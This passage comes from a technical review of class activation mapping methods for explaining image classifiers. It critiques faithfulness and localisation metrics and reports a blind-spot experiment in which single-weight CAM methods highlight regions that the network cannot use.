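Multiplying the picture by this heatmap only halves its brightness, which most classifiers tolerate, so the drop is near 0. Complexity is 0.5. If the two odd pixels always sit in the same place, the second heatmap is identical to the first and Coherency is 1. ADCC is then 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, even though the heatmap contains no information about the image or the network. The heatmap scored low on ROAD, as did two other trivial heatmaps, one random and one almost entirely 1.

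Their replacement, ARCC, keeps the formula but puts ROAD in place of $1-\text{AD}$:

$$\text{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

Unlike ROAD, ARCC depends on the heatmap's values. When the researchers raised the values to the power of 1/8, ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. But this makes the score easy to manipulate. Squaring every value would keep the ranking and lower Complexity, so it would probably raise ARCC without adding information to the heatmap. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) goes further and searches for CAM formulas that maximise whichever measure the user picks.

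### Tests with known answers

A trivial heatmap can show that a test is bad, but confirming that a test is good requires a known correct answer. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore made pictures for which they knew what the network must have used. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes varied in colour, size, angle and position, and many were very small. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, which therefore gave no clue to the class. The networks classified about 99% of the test pictures correctly, so they must have relied on the shapes.

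One study ran ten heatmap methods on four networks and compared each heatmap $H$ with the true outline $G$ by cosine similarity, $H\cdot G/(\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert)$. It then correlated each test's scores with this similarity. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest.

They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, an existing dataset of artificial birds with removable parts. Its score averages three measures: whether a heatmap covers the parts the network needs, whether each part's importance matches how much the output changes when that part is missing, and whether the heatmap shifts to the right parts for a different class. Average Drop came last again, but ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

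The evidence against Average Drop is therefore strong, since it failed in both settings and with a trivial heatmap. There is weaker evidence that ARCC is better than ROAD. The targets in the synthetic pictures are often tiny, and cosine similarity falls when a heatmap spreads beyond them. ARCC penalises spread directly, so its advantage on these pictures is little evidence that it measures faithfulness better in general. The advantage disappeared on FunnyBirds, where the correct answer has a different form.

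The outline is also an imperfect reference for scoring heatmaps, because a network could recognise a triangle from its corners, and a faithful heatmap that marked only the corners would score lower. The same paper also uses ARCC to judge RefineCAM, its own method, which multiplies together heatmaps from several layers. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 makes them smaller, which by itself tends to lower Complexity.

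### How blur alone changes the scores

Comparing a coarse heatmap with a fine one requires a test whose score doesn't change with blur alone. Blur changes both deletion and insertion scores, often in opposite directions.

Novello and colleagues tested a method that divides the image into a grid of patches, hides random combinations of them and measures how strongly the model's output depends on each patch. On MobileNetV2 and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing the grid from 6 patches wide to 10 improved the deletion score slightly, from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

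Their explanation is that a heatmap that picks out a few important spots does better on deletion because the probability falls fast, while a more spread-out heatmap does better on insertion because it restores useful context early. Some of the change in insertion could also be noise, since more patches are harder to estimate from the same number of masked images.

*Poly-CAM* and several other papers subtract deletion from insertion to get one overall score. In the experiment by Novello and colleagues, this score falls from 0.305 to 0.250 as the grid gets finer. The finer heatmap would therefore look less faithful if a paper reported only this difference, but more faithful if it reported only deletion.

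Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested heatmaps with no information in them. They put a smooth blob at a random position, then made a second version by scattering the blob's pixels across the image. They scored 1,000 heatmaps of each type and, for comparison, real heatmaps made from pixel gradients:

| Heatmap | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
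|---|---|---|---|
| Random smooth blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |
| Real pixel gradients | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |

On deletion, the random scattered pixels did nearly as well as the real gradients, presumably because black dots all over a picture damage every object in it, while a single black blob leaves most of the picture intact. The two random heatmaps also differ by 0.059 on the combined score in the last column, although Muzellec and colleagues conclude that this score has no apparent bias. In the same paper, Grad-CAM differs from Grad-CAM++, one of its best-known successors, by only about 0.02.

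They did find a clear bias in another measure, μFidelity, which blanks random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the network's output with the total heatmap value of those pixels. The scattered heatmaps scored 0.310 and the blobs 0.140, though neither depended on the network.

ROAD may have the opposite bias. It fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, which restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly. Removing scattered pixels should therefore barely change the image, while removing a connected patch destroys real content.

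For real heatmaps, the effect of smoothing depends on the method. When Muzellec and colleagues filtered the finest detail out of the gradients, the combined score for plain pixel gradients on ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.28. They had chosen the filter strength that maximised this score on other images. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), one smoothing technique raised insertion by 0.84% but made deletion 16.2% worse.

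A fairer comparison would blur the fine heatmap to the coarse one's resolution before scoring it again. If it still scores better, its advantage can't come from sharpness alone. New measures don't necessarily solve the problem. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) criticises existing tests for focusing on global features, and proposes a score that rises when a heatmap influences the prediction while covering a smaller area, which builds a preference for compact heatmaps into the test.

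### Randomising the network

An older check tests only whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heatmap each time. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. In a second version, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels.

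Grad-CAM passed, but some of the sharpest heatmaps failed. Draelos and Carin list among the failures Guided Grad-CAM, the combined map that Selvaraju and colleagues used to show a tiger cat's stripes.

Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. In the earlier example with two feature maps, Grad-CAM takes its weights from the head, so randomising the head would change the heatmap. Yet with the original head, Grad-CAM highlighted a cell that had no effect on the score.

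Researchers still use the check. Muzellec and colleagues used it to confirm that their filter did not change which methods pass. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reran it on several methods. One heatmap for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original after every layer had been randomised.

### Overlap with a marked object

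Researchers commonly measure localisation in four ways.

**Intersection over union (IoU)** is the overlap score from the bone tumour study. With $R$ for the highlighted region and $G$ for the marked object,

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area}(R\cap G)}{\text{area}(R\cup G)}.$$

A heatmap has no definite edge, so it needs a threshold to separate highlighted pixels from the rest. Draelos and Carin tried 49 thresholds and kept the best one for each combination of method, class and network, so that a poorly chosen threshold would not distort the comparison.

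**Bounding-box error** is the share of images for which the network names the wrong class or the box around the highlighted region doesn't match the marked box. A match usually requires an IoU of at least 0.5. The measure therefore combines localisation errors with classification errors, which no heatmap could fix. For the original GoogLeNet in the CAM experiments, classification errors made up 31.9 of the 60.1 percentage points of error. A box also discards the region's outline, so a blob and a precise tracing of a bird get the same result if they extend equally far in each direction. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) avoids this measure because turning a heatmap into a box takes extra rules that differ between studies.

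**The pointing game** counts a hit if the heatmap's brightest pixel is inside the marked object and a miss if it isn't. The score is the percentage of hits. In the RISE experiments with ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, CAM scored 90.6% and RISE scored 88.9%. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *CAMAL* that the rest of the heatmap could be anywhere without changing the score.

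**The energy share** is the fraction of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the marked object:

$$\text{Energy share}=\frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in G}H_{uv}}{\sum_{u,v}H_{uv}}.$$

A uniform heatmap gets a score equal to the fraction of the image the object covers, so the baseline score is high for large objects. Bounding boxes also inflate the score because they count the background in their corners as part of the object.

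These measures can disagree completely about the same heatmap. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and the heatmap comes from a 7 × 7 grid with one bright cell. The object is a square 8 pixels wide, exactly at that cell's centre. Bilinear upsampling turns the cell into a blob 64 pixels wide, and the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit |
| IoU with the best threshold | About 0.7 |
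| IoU of the boxes, with a threshold at 20% of the maximum | About 0.02, a clear miss |
| Energy share | About 5% |

The blur doesn't affect the pointing game, and a well-chosen threshold removes most of it, but the energy share includes all of it. Even if the object were 32 pixels wide, as large as the cell's own patch of the image, only 56% of the brightness would fall inside it. The energy share is therefore more informative than the pointing game for judging whether a heatmap is sharper.

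*Playing the Network Backward* reports a case in which a coarse heatmap won the pointing game. KernelSHAP, which divides the picture into about 80 patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same value, scored 96.1%, about ten points more than one of the paper's own methods. But all the pixels in its top patch tied for brightest, and the scoring counted a hit if any of them fell on the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from that patch, KernelSHAP scored lower than the paper's method.

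Smoothing alone can also improve localisation. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and checks whether the heatmap for a class falls on the right photograph. Smoothing significantly improved two gradient methods at the input and in the middle layers. An extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), suggests that this is because positive and negative values are mixed together like noise before smoothing, whereas afterwards the positive ones gather around the object. It also found that Grad-CAM localised better in later layers, so methods should be compared at the same layer.

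### Whether overlap says anything about faithfulness

Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. A correct explanation marks the locations that the network used, which may be outside the object, as with the trains and their tracks. People can't mark these locations by hand because they don't know which ones the network used. The same objection applies to studies that ask people how well a heatmap fits the object, since those people are in effect estimating the IoU by eye.

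Petsiuk and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, and experimental evidence also supports it. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the settings with the best localisation put 71% of the heatmap's total inside the object, compared with 64% for the best existing method. But the same settings did worse than existing methods on tests that remove pixels.

In the *Where's Waldo?* pictures, the background can't help the network, so overlap with the shape is some evidence of whether the heatmap is faithful. Draelos and Carin therefore go too far in concluding that only a mathematical proof can show whether a method is faithful. Their objection to measuring overlap does hold for ordinary photographs, where objects and backgrounds go together. Proofs also have limits. Theirs covers networks with a single fully connected layer after the last feature maps, and it concerns cells rather than pixels.

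Overlap is still useful for judging a network. If a heatmap method is exact for that network, a low IoU means the network relies on things outside the object. Hundal and colleagues used IoU this way when they trained networks to focus on marked objects. Grad-CAM heatmaps for their ResNet, which classified pet breeds, had an average IoU of 67%, compared with 2.5% for those of a network trained with rougher guidance about where to focus. The researchers tested faithfulness separately.

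Overlap also matters when a heatmap is used to produce object labels. Drawing outlines by hand is slow, so many researchers train a classifier on whole-image labels and turn its heatmaps into rough outlines to train another network. These outlines need to cover the whole object, however the classifier reached its decision. Classifiers often rely on a small, distinctive part, such as a bird's head, and a faithful heatmap would mark only that part. In Draelos and Carin's own comparison, Grad-CAM had a slightly higher average IoU than HiResCAM, and they suspect this is because Grad-CAM's heatmaps spread beyond the places the network used.

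## Better single weights, and a test they fail

Most of Grad-CAM's successors still multiply each feature map by one number and differ only in how they compute it. Some use higher derivatives, some run the network again on altered inputs, and one uses game theory. Several beat Grad-CAM on the standard tests, usually by small margins. But in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier that cannot use the bottom of the image, and every single-weight method they tried put some brightness there.

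### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM gives more weight to feature maps that respond over a large area. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. Values and gradients are 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the gradients gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region almost vanishes from the heatmap, although each of its cells affects the score as much as any other active cell. Similarly, in a photograph of several dogs, a dog that activates fewer cells can fade.

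Grad-CAM++ gives every cell a coefficient before adding up the gradients. Write $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the class score at a cell and $T_k$ for the sum of all cells in map $k$. The weight of the map is then

$$\alpha^c_k=\sum_{i,j}\beta^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^k_{ij}\big),\qquad \beta^k_{ij}=\frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2+T_k\,(g^k_{ij})^3}=\frac{1}{2+T_k\,g^k_{ij}}.$$

(This omits a factor shared by every map, which rescaling removes. The last step assumes a nonzero gradient.) The coefficients come from second and third derivatives. In a head built from linear layers and ReLUs, the second derivative of the score is zero, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues first exponentiate the score. The higher derivatives then become powers of the ordinary gradient, so one backward pass is enough.

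In the example with 80 cells, the formula gives weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The largest weight is less than twice the smallest, compared with 7.5 times under Grad-CAM.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this as "pixel-wise weighting", and the coefficients do differ from cell to cell. But the sum over $i$ and $j$ turns them into one number per map, and the final heatmap is again

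$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The coefficients change how bright a map is as a whole. They can't change which of its cells are bright.

The earlier example with a fully connected head makes this concrete. The first map had a 4 in both left cells, but the head used only the upper one. The second had a 2 in both right cells, where the upper cell raised the score and the lower cell reduced it. For the first map, Grad-CAM++ gives a weight of 1/(2 + 8) = 0.1. For the second, it ignores the negative gradient and gives 1/(2 + 4) ≈ 0.17. The heatmap is

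$$0.1\,A^1+0.17\,A^2\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.33\\0.4&0.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-left cell, which has no effect on the score, is still as bright as the cell above it. The bottom-right cell is now bright too, although it lowered the score by 2 and was dark in the Grad-CAM map.

On real photographs, Grad-CAM++ often covers more of the objects. In *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025) show a picture of several swans. Grad-CAM mainly highlights the two most visible swans, while Grad-CAM++ also highlights some that are only partly in view. The researchers point out that the classifier might still recognise the picture from a partial swan if the two most visible ones were gone, so which heatmap is better depends on what the user wants to know.

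Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on VGG-16 using Average Drop, a metric they introduced in the same paper. The drop was 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and 19.5% and 28.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007. They also counted how often the masked image got a higher probability than the original. Grad-CAM++ did better on ImageNet, with 17.1% against 13.4%, but worse on VOC, with 19.0% against 21.4%.

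Broad heatmaps score better on Average Drop, and Grad-CAM++ is designed to produce them, so breadth alone may explain part of the gain. Its lead in localisation also depends on the threshold. On VOC 2012, with a threshold at 25% of the maximum, the IoU was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. With no threshold, it was 0.34 and 0.33. If each method used its best tested threshold, the lead would shrink from 0.10 to 0.05.

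In a user study, 13 people with no background in the field compared heatmaps for 250 images. Grad-CAM++ received 44% of the votes and Grad-CAM 22%, and the rest rated the two the same. The participants chose the heatmap that best described the object, so their votes measure how well each method seemed to locate it. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret the votes as a sign of trust in the network.

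### XGrad-CAM

A gradient at an inactive cell influences Grad-CAM's weight even though that cell adds nothing to the heatmap. XGrad-CAM, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects this by weighting each gradient by the cell's share of the map's total activation:

$$\alpha^c_k=\sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{T_k}\,g^k_{ij}.$$

Multiplying the map by this weight and adding up its cells gives $\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,g^k_{ij}$, the sum of each activation times its own gradient. With a linear head, this is exactly what the map contributed to the score. In the example above, the first map gets a weight of 0.5, so each left cell shows 2. Their total of 4 is correct, but all of it came from the upper cell. XGrad-CAM therefore assigns the right total to each map but distributes it incorrectly among the cells.

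Global average pooling removes even this difference between XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM, because it makes all the gradients in a map equal, so any weighted average of them is the same. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) reports results consistent with this. On ResNet-50, the two methods had the same Average Drop to two decimals, 46.38% for photographs of birds and 29.53% for cars. On VGG-16, which has no such pooling, they differed slightly. The Average Drop for birds was 38.56% with XGrad-CAM and 38.88% with Grad-CAM.

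### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Gradients can also be close to zero for important features where the network's response has levelled off, and no averaging scheme can fix this. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, both from 2020, avoid gradients and instead measure how the network's output changes when the input or the feature maps change substantially.

Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the map is active stay visible. It then runs the network on the masked image. Write $H_k$ for the mask, $f^c$ for the score of class $c$ and $x_b$ for a baseline image, such as a black one. The weights are

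$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}},\qquad s_k=f^c(x\odot H_k)-f^c(x_b).$$

Published descriptions differ on the baseline. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a black image by default, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest the original image. The choice makes no difference in the formula above, because subtracting the same number from every $s_k$ leaves the weights unchanged.

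Score-CAM measures the effect of a region of the image, not of a feature map. Its weight depends on map $k$ only through the shape of the mask, so two maps that are active in the same places get the same weight, even if the head uses only one of them.

Ablation-CAM tests the feature maps directly. It sets one map to zero, recomputes the score and records the relative fall:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{S^c-S^c_{-k}}{S^c},$$

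where $S^c_{-k}$ is the score without map $k$. In the example with the fully connected head, removing the first map lowers the score from 4 to 0, which gives a weight of 1. Removing the second leaves the score at 4, because its two contributions cancel, so its weight is 0. Both left cells are again equally bright.

Both methods are slow because they need a separate run for every feature map, or 512 runs for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50, though Ablation-CAM repeats only the head.

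### LIFT-CAM

Removing one map at a time can make useful maps look useless. If two maps detect the same thing and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, address this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result fairly among its players.

Here the players are the feature maps and the result is the class score. All maps start at zero and join one by one in some order, and a map's credit is the change in the score when it joins. Its Shapley value, here called a SHAP value, is its average credit over all possible orders. VGG-16 has 512 maps, too many to try every order, so Jung and Oh sampled some of them. On VOC pictures, the Average Drop was 22.9% with one random order and 16.7% with 100.

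Even 100 orders take far too long for routine use. LIFT-CAM replaces them with DeepLIFT, an existing method that takes the difference between the actual score and the score with all maps at zero, and divides it among the cells in a single backward pass. LIFT-CAM weights each map by the sum of its cells' shares. Jung and Oh prove that these weights equal the exact SHAP values if the head is linear.

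This last addition discards useful information. In the example with the fully connected head, DeepLIFT correctly gives the four locations shares of 4, 2, 0 and −2. LIFT-CAM adds the shares within each map to get weights of 4 and 0, then multiplies each whole map by its weight, so both left cells end up at 16.

For a comparison on VGG-16, Jung and Oh ran six methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

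| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Energy share in the box (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.9% | 0.443 | 0.089 | 47.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5% | 0.435 | 0.097 | 49.1% |
| XGrad-CAM | 31.4% | 0.446 | 0.088 | 47.9% |
| Score-CAM | 29.9% | 0.435 | 0.100 | 51.1% |
| Ablation-CAM | 29.4% | 0.469 | 0.087 | 51.9% |
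| LIFT-CAM | 29.2% | 0.471 | 0.087 | 52.4% |

LIFT-CAM came first in every column, but Ablation-CAM was so close that speed is the main reason to prefer LIFT-CAM. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM did worse than plain Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM by only 1.4 points in Average Drop, compared with almost 10 in its own paper.

All the differences are modest. LIFT-CAM beats Grad-CAM by 0.031 on insertion minus deletion. Novello and colleagues saw a larger change, 0.055, just from making one method's grid finer.

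Jung and Oh also compared each method's weights with SHAP values, which they estimated from 10,000 orders. On ImageNet, the cosine similarity was 0.98 for LIFT-CAM, 0.97 for Ablation-CAM, 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.20 for Score-CAM. Score-CAM's low figure is unsurprising if Score-CAM measures regions rather than maps. The comparison is less fair to Grad-CAM, because its weight estimates the change in the score per unit of activation, while a SHAP value credits the whole map, including its activation. The two would therefore differ even on a network where Grad-CAM is exact.

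### EigenCAM

EigenCAM does not use the class score. Each cell position has one value per feature map, so the last layer of ResNet-50 gives 49 lists of 2,048 numbers. EigenCAM finds the first principal component of these lists, which is the combination of maps that accounts for the most variation among the lists. It then uses this component to weight the maps, again with one number per map.

The method is fast and needs no gradients, but it produces the same heatmap for every class, so in a photograph of a dog and a cat it can't show which pixels support "dog". It can still do well on tests when the picture has one dominant object. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) tested it with ResNet-50 on photographs of flowers, where its Average Drop of 31.3% was the lowest, and so the best, of the six established methods. But its masked images raised the class probability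 least often, in 3.8% of cases. Sahar and colleagues suggest that it keeps enough of the flower for recognition without sharpening the evidence for a particular species.

### What the new weights do on a ResNet

On a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives each cell's exact share of the class score, apart from scale and the removal of negative values. Weights in any other proportion will generally distort those shares. In the earlier pooled example, the head's weights were 3 and 1, the maps averaged 2 and 1, and the score was 7, and each left cell contributed six times as much as each right cell.

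| Method | Weights of the two maps | Left cell compared with right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM | 0.75 and 0.25 | 6 to 1 (exact) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.38 and 0.33 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.86 and 0.14 | 12 to 1 |
| LIFT-CAM | 6 and 1 | 12 to 1 |

Grad-CAM++ flattens the contrast, as it was designed to. Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM double it because their weights already include each map's activation, and the heatmap then multiplies by the activation again. LIFT-CAM's weights of 6 and 1, for example, are the exact contributions of the two maps and add up to the score.

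So if one of these methods does better than Grad-CAM on a standard ResNet, it can't be because it recovers the contributions to the score more accurately. Its heatmap may suit the test better, or it may measure something other than those contributions.

### Finer-CAM

Finer-CAM is designed to highlight what distinguishes a class from similar classes, rather than everything that raises its score. For example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds, and the most visible difference between them is the colour of their wings. A Grad-CAM heatmap for "blue grosbeak" mostly highlights the body, because blue plumage raises the score. Blue plumage also raises the score for "grandala", so the two heatmaps look nearly the same.

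Zhang and colleagues therefore explain the difference between two scores, $S^c-\gamma S^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, the new weight is

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k=\alpha^c_k-\gamma\,\alpha^d_k.$$

If a feature map supports both birds equally, its weight shrinks, while a map that supports only the grosbeak keeps its full weight. By default, Finer-CAM uses $\gamma=0.6$ and averages the result over the three most similar classes. The subtraction has to come before the final ReLU, because Zhang and colleagues got a noisy result when they subtracted one finished heatmap from the other.

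They tested the method on an image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, after adding a linear classifier. On the CUB collection of 200 bird species, the energy share inside the box rose from 58.2% with Grad-CAM to 62.9%. On photographs of cars, it rose only from 56.1% to 56.5%. Deletion improved from 0.079 to 0.076 on Birds-525, a larger bird collection, and stayed at 0.024 on CUB and the car photographs.

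Zhang and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor test here because it tracks only one class. They instead remove the brightest 5% of pixels and measure how much further the probability of the correct class falls than that of its closest rival, which they call relative drop. On Birds-525, it rose from 0.174 to 0.192. This supports the claim that the heatmap finds distinguishing features, but the test measures almost exactly what the formula computes. They note that comparing against only the second-ranked class optimises the measure directly. The choice of rival also matters a great deal, since relative drop against the fourth-ranked class was 0.174, no better than with no comparison.

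The comparison also addresses an objection that Oh and Noh raise against CAM weights in general. Suppose someone adds 5 to one feature map's weight for every class. All the scores rise by the same amount, so softmax gives the same probabilities, but every class's heatmap now contains five extra copies of that feature map. Two classifiers can therefore produce identical probabilities but different heatmaps. Subtracting the rival class's weights in full would cancel such a shift, and with $\gamma=0.6$ Finer-CAM cancels 60% of it.

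Oh and Noh instead add a second head that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, train it on the frozen feature maps, and compute the heatmap from it. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, Average Drop fell from 46.4% to 19.1% for birds and from 29.5% to 3.7% for cars. But the original head still makes the model's prediction, while the heatmap explains the new head's output, so even a large improvement in Average Drop doesn't show that the heatmap describes the original decision any better.

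Finer-CAM avoids that problem because it uses the classifier's own scores. On a pooled linear head, its weights break down the score difference exactly. But it still uses one weight per map and the same grid, so if the wing and the body fall in the same cell, comparing classes cannot separate them.

### ADAPT-CAM

In 2026, Sahar and colleagues proposed ADAPT-CAM, which sets its parameters separately for each image. It makes heavier use of spatial information than earlier single-weight methods, in four steps:

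1. Multiply the positive gradient at each cell by the cell's local contrast, which is how far its value lies from the average of its surroundings, measured in standard deviations.
2. Scale the result for each map by a factor that shrinks if the gradients change quickly around the current activations, since a gradient is then a less reliable guide.
3. Add up the cells to get one number per map, rank the maps by it, and progressively reduce the weight of those further down the ranking.
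4. Multiply the original feature maps by these weights, add them up and smooth the result slightly.

The addition in step 3 has the same effect as the one in Grad-CAM++: local contrast helps decide which maps count but doesn't change the pattern within each map. The contrast also isn't especially local, since on ResNet-50 the surroundings average about five cells wide on a grid seven cells wide.

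On 500 ImageNet pictures and ResNet-50, ADAPT-CAM's Average Drop was 19.1%, less than half the next best result, 41.2% for Grad-CAM++. It barely led on tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels. Insertion was 0.530, against 0.523 for Score-CAM, with a standard error of about 0.013 on each, and Deletion was 0.084, against 0.088 for EigenCAM. The most likely explanation is that its heatmap is brighter overall and hides less of the picture, which would lower Average Drop even if the ranking hardly improved. Sahar and colleagues don't report how much the heatmaps overlap with marked objects, which could settle this.

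On vision transformers, the clearest gain was in the deletion score. With DINOv2, it fell to 0.104, compared with 0.315 for RISE, the best of the other methods, a difference far too large for sampling error to explain. Average Drop was 7.3%, compared with 8.8% for the next best method, a much smaller lead than on ResNet-50.

The smaller gains call for caution because the method's scores differed widely between two experiments. In their test of each component, Sahar and colleagues ran the complete method on 250 ImageNet pictures with DenseNet-121 and got an insertion score of 0.674. In the main experiment, on 500 pictures and the same network, the score was 0.582. This gap is more than 20 times ADAPT-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM++ in the main experiment.

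The other detail is that two baselines, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, had different Average Drops on ResNet-50 in this study, 54.1% and 64.9%. The two methods should give the same result on that network if both use the feature maps that enter the pooling, and they did for Oh and Noh. The implementations here may have taken the maps from slightly different points in the network or processed them differently, and either would make the comparison between methods less reliable.

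Eshghi and colleagues conclude from their review that no single weighting rule guarantees faithfulness, high resolution and low computation together. Work by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, who used a program to search for formulas that maximise a chosen measure, supports this conclusion. Maximising the insertion score produced a formula whose heatmaps closely resembled Score-CAM's, while maximising a different measure produced a different formula. Standard tests alone therefore can't identify the correct weights, but a network with a known blind spot can at least expose wrong ones.

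### A theorem about an untrained network

Taimeskhanov and colleagues begin with a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has one layer of filters, a ReLU, a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each small block, and a linear layer with a separate weight for every remaining cell. They set all the weights for the lower half of the grid to zero, so the score can't depend on that half. The other parameters are random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, as in an untrained network.

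The theorem concerns the average Grad-CAM heatmap over all such random networks. If the network has more than 20 filters, the average is greater than zero at every cell whose image patch isn't completely black. The guaranteed minimum grows with the brightness of the patch and the number of filters. It doesn't depend on which half of the image the patch is in, even though the network ignores one half.

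Grad-CAM computes one weight per map from the gradients in the upper half and applies it to the lower half as well. In a random network, these weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at an unseen cell is too. The final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average is positive.

This also means the theorem doesn't show that every unseen cell lights up. In any one random network, an active cell in the unseen half has about an even chance of being bright. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research suggesting that some networks stay close to their random starting point during training, but they acknowledge that the theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer. They then ran an experiment to test whether the effect survives training.

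### A trained network with a blind spot

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (IJCAI 2025) also describes the experiment, which uses a version of VGG-16 without the last pooling layer. Its final feature maps have 14 × 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, all the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells stay at zero throughout training on ImageNet, so the rest of the head receives information only from the top five rows.

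The blind area covers a smaller share of the image than the nine rows of cells do of the feature map, because the receptive fields of the top five rows reach far down. Tracing the connections back through the convolutions shows that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, can't affect any score. The network still classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the cut. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to ImageNet objects usually being near the centre.

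They then made two sets of 100 pictures, one for each of 100 animal classes. Every picture has an animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind area:

- **STACK-MIX** joins two real photographs. The top 170 rows of pixels come from one and the bottom 54 from the other, which leaves a visible seam.
- **STACK-GEN** avoids the seam. The image generator DALL·E 3 drew one animal stacked on top of another, and the researchers cropped the results so that the lower animal was mostly in the blind area.

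For each picture, they computed heatmaps for the class that the network predicted. They measured the brightness in the blind area as

$$\mu=100\times\frac{\lVert H_{\text{bottom}}\rVert_2}{\lVert H\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. A perfect heatmap scores 0. This is a ratio of magnitudes rather than an ordinary percentage, so the scores for the top and bottom of a heatmap don't add up to 100. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score about 49, the square root of 0.24 times 100.

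| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method with a single weight per map failed. The results were nearly the same on both sets of images, so the seam in STACK-MIX doesn't explain them. Results varied a lot from image to image, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX, so the small differences between Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM mean little on 100 images.

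The larger differences fit how the methods work. EigenCAM ignores the head, which is where the cut is, and it did slightly worse than a uniform heatmap. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, so it has no negative weights to cancel brightness in the blind area.

Opti-CAM searches for the weights that maximise the class score of the masked image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned its search for a low Average Drop, and it still did worse than every other class-specific method. So a heatmap can do well on Average Drop while highlighting parts of the image that have no effect on the network.

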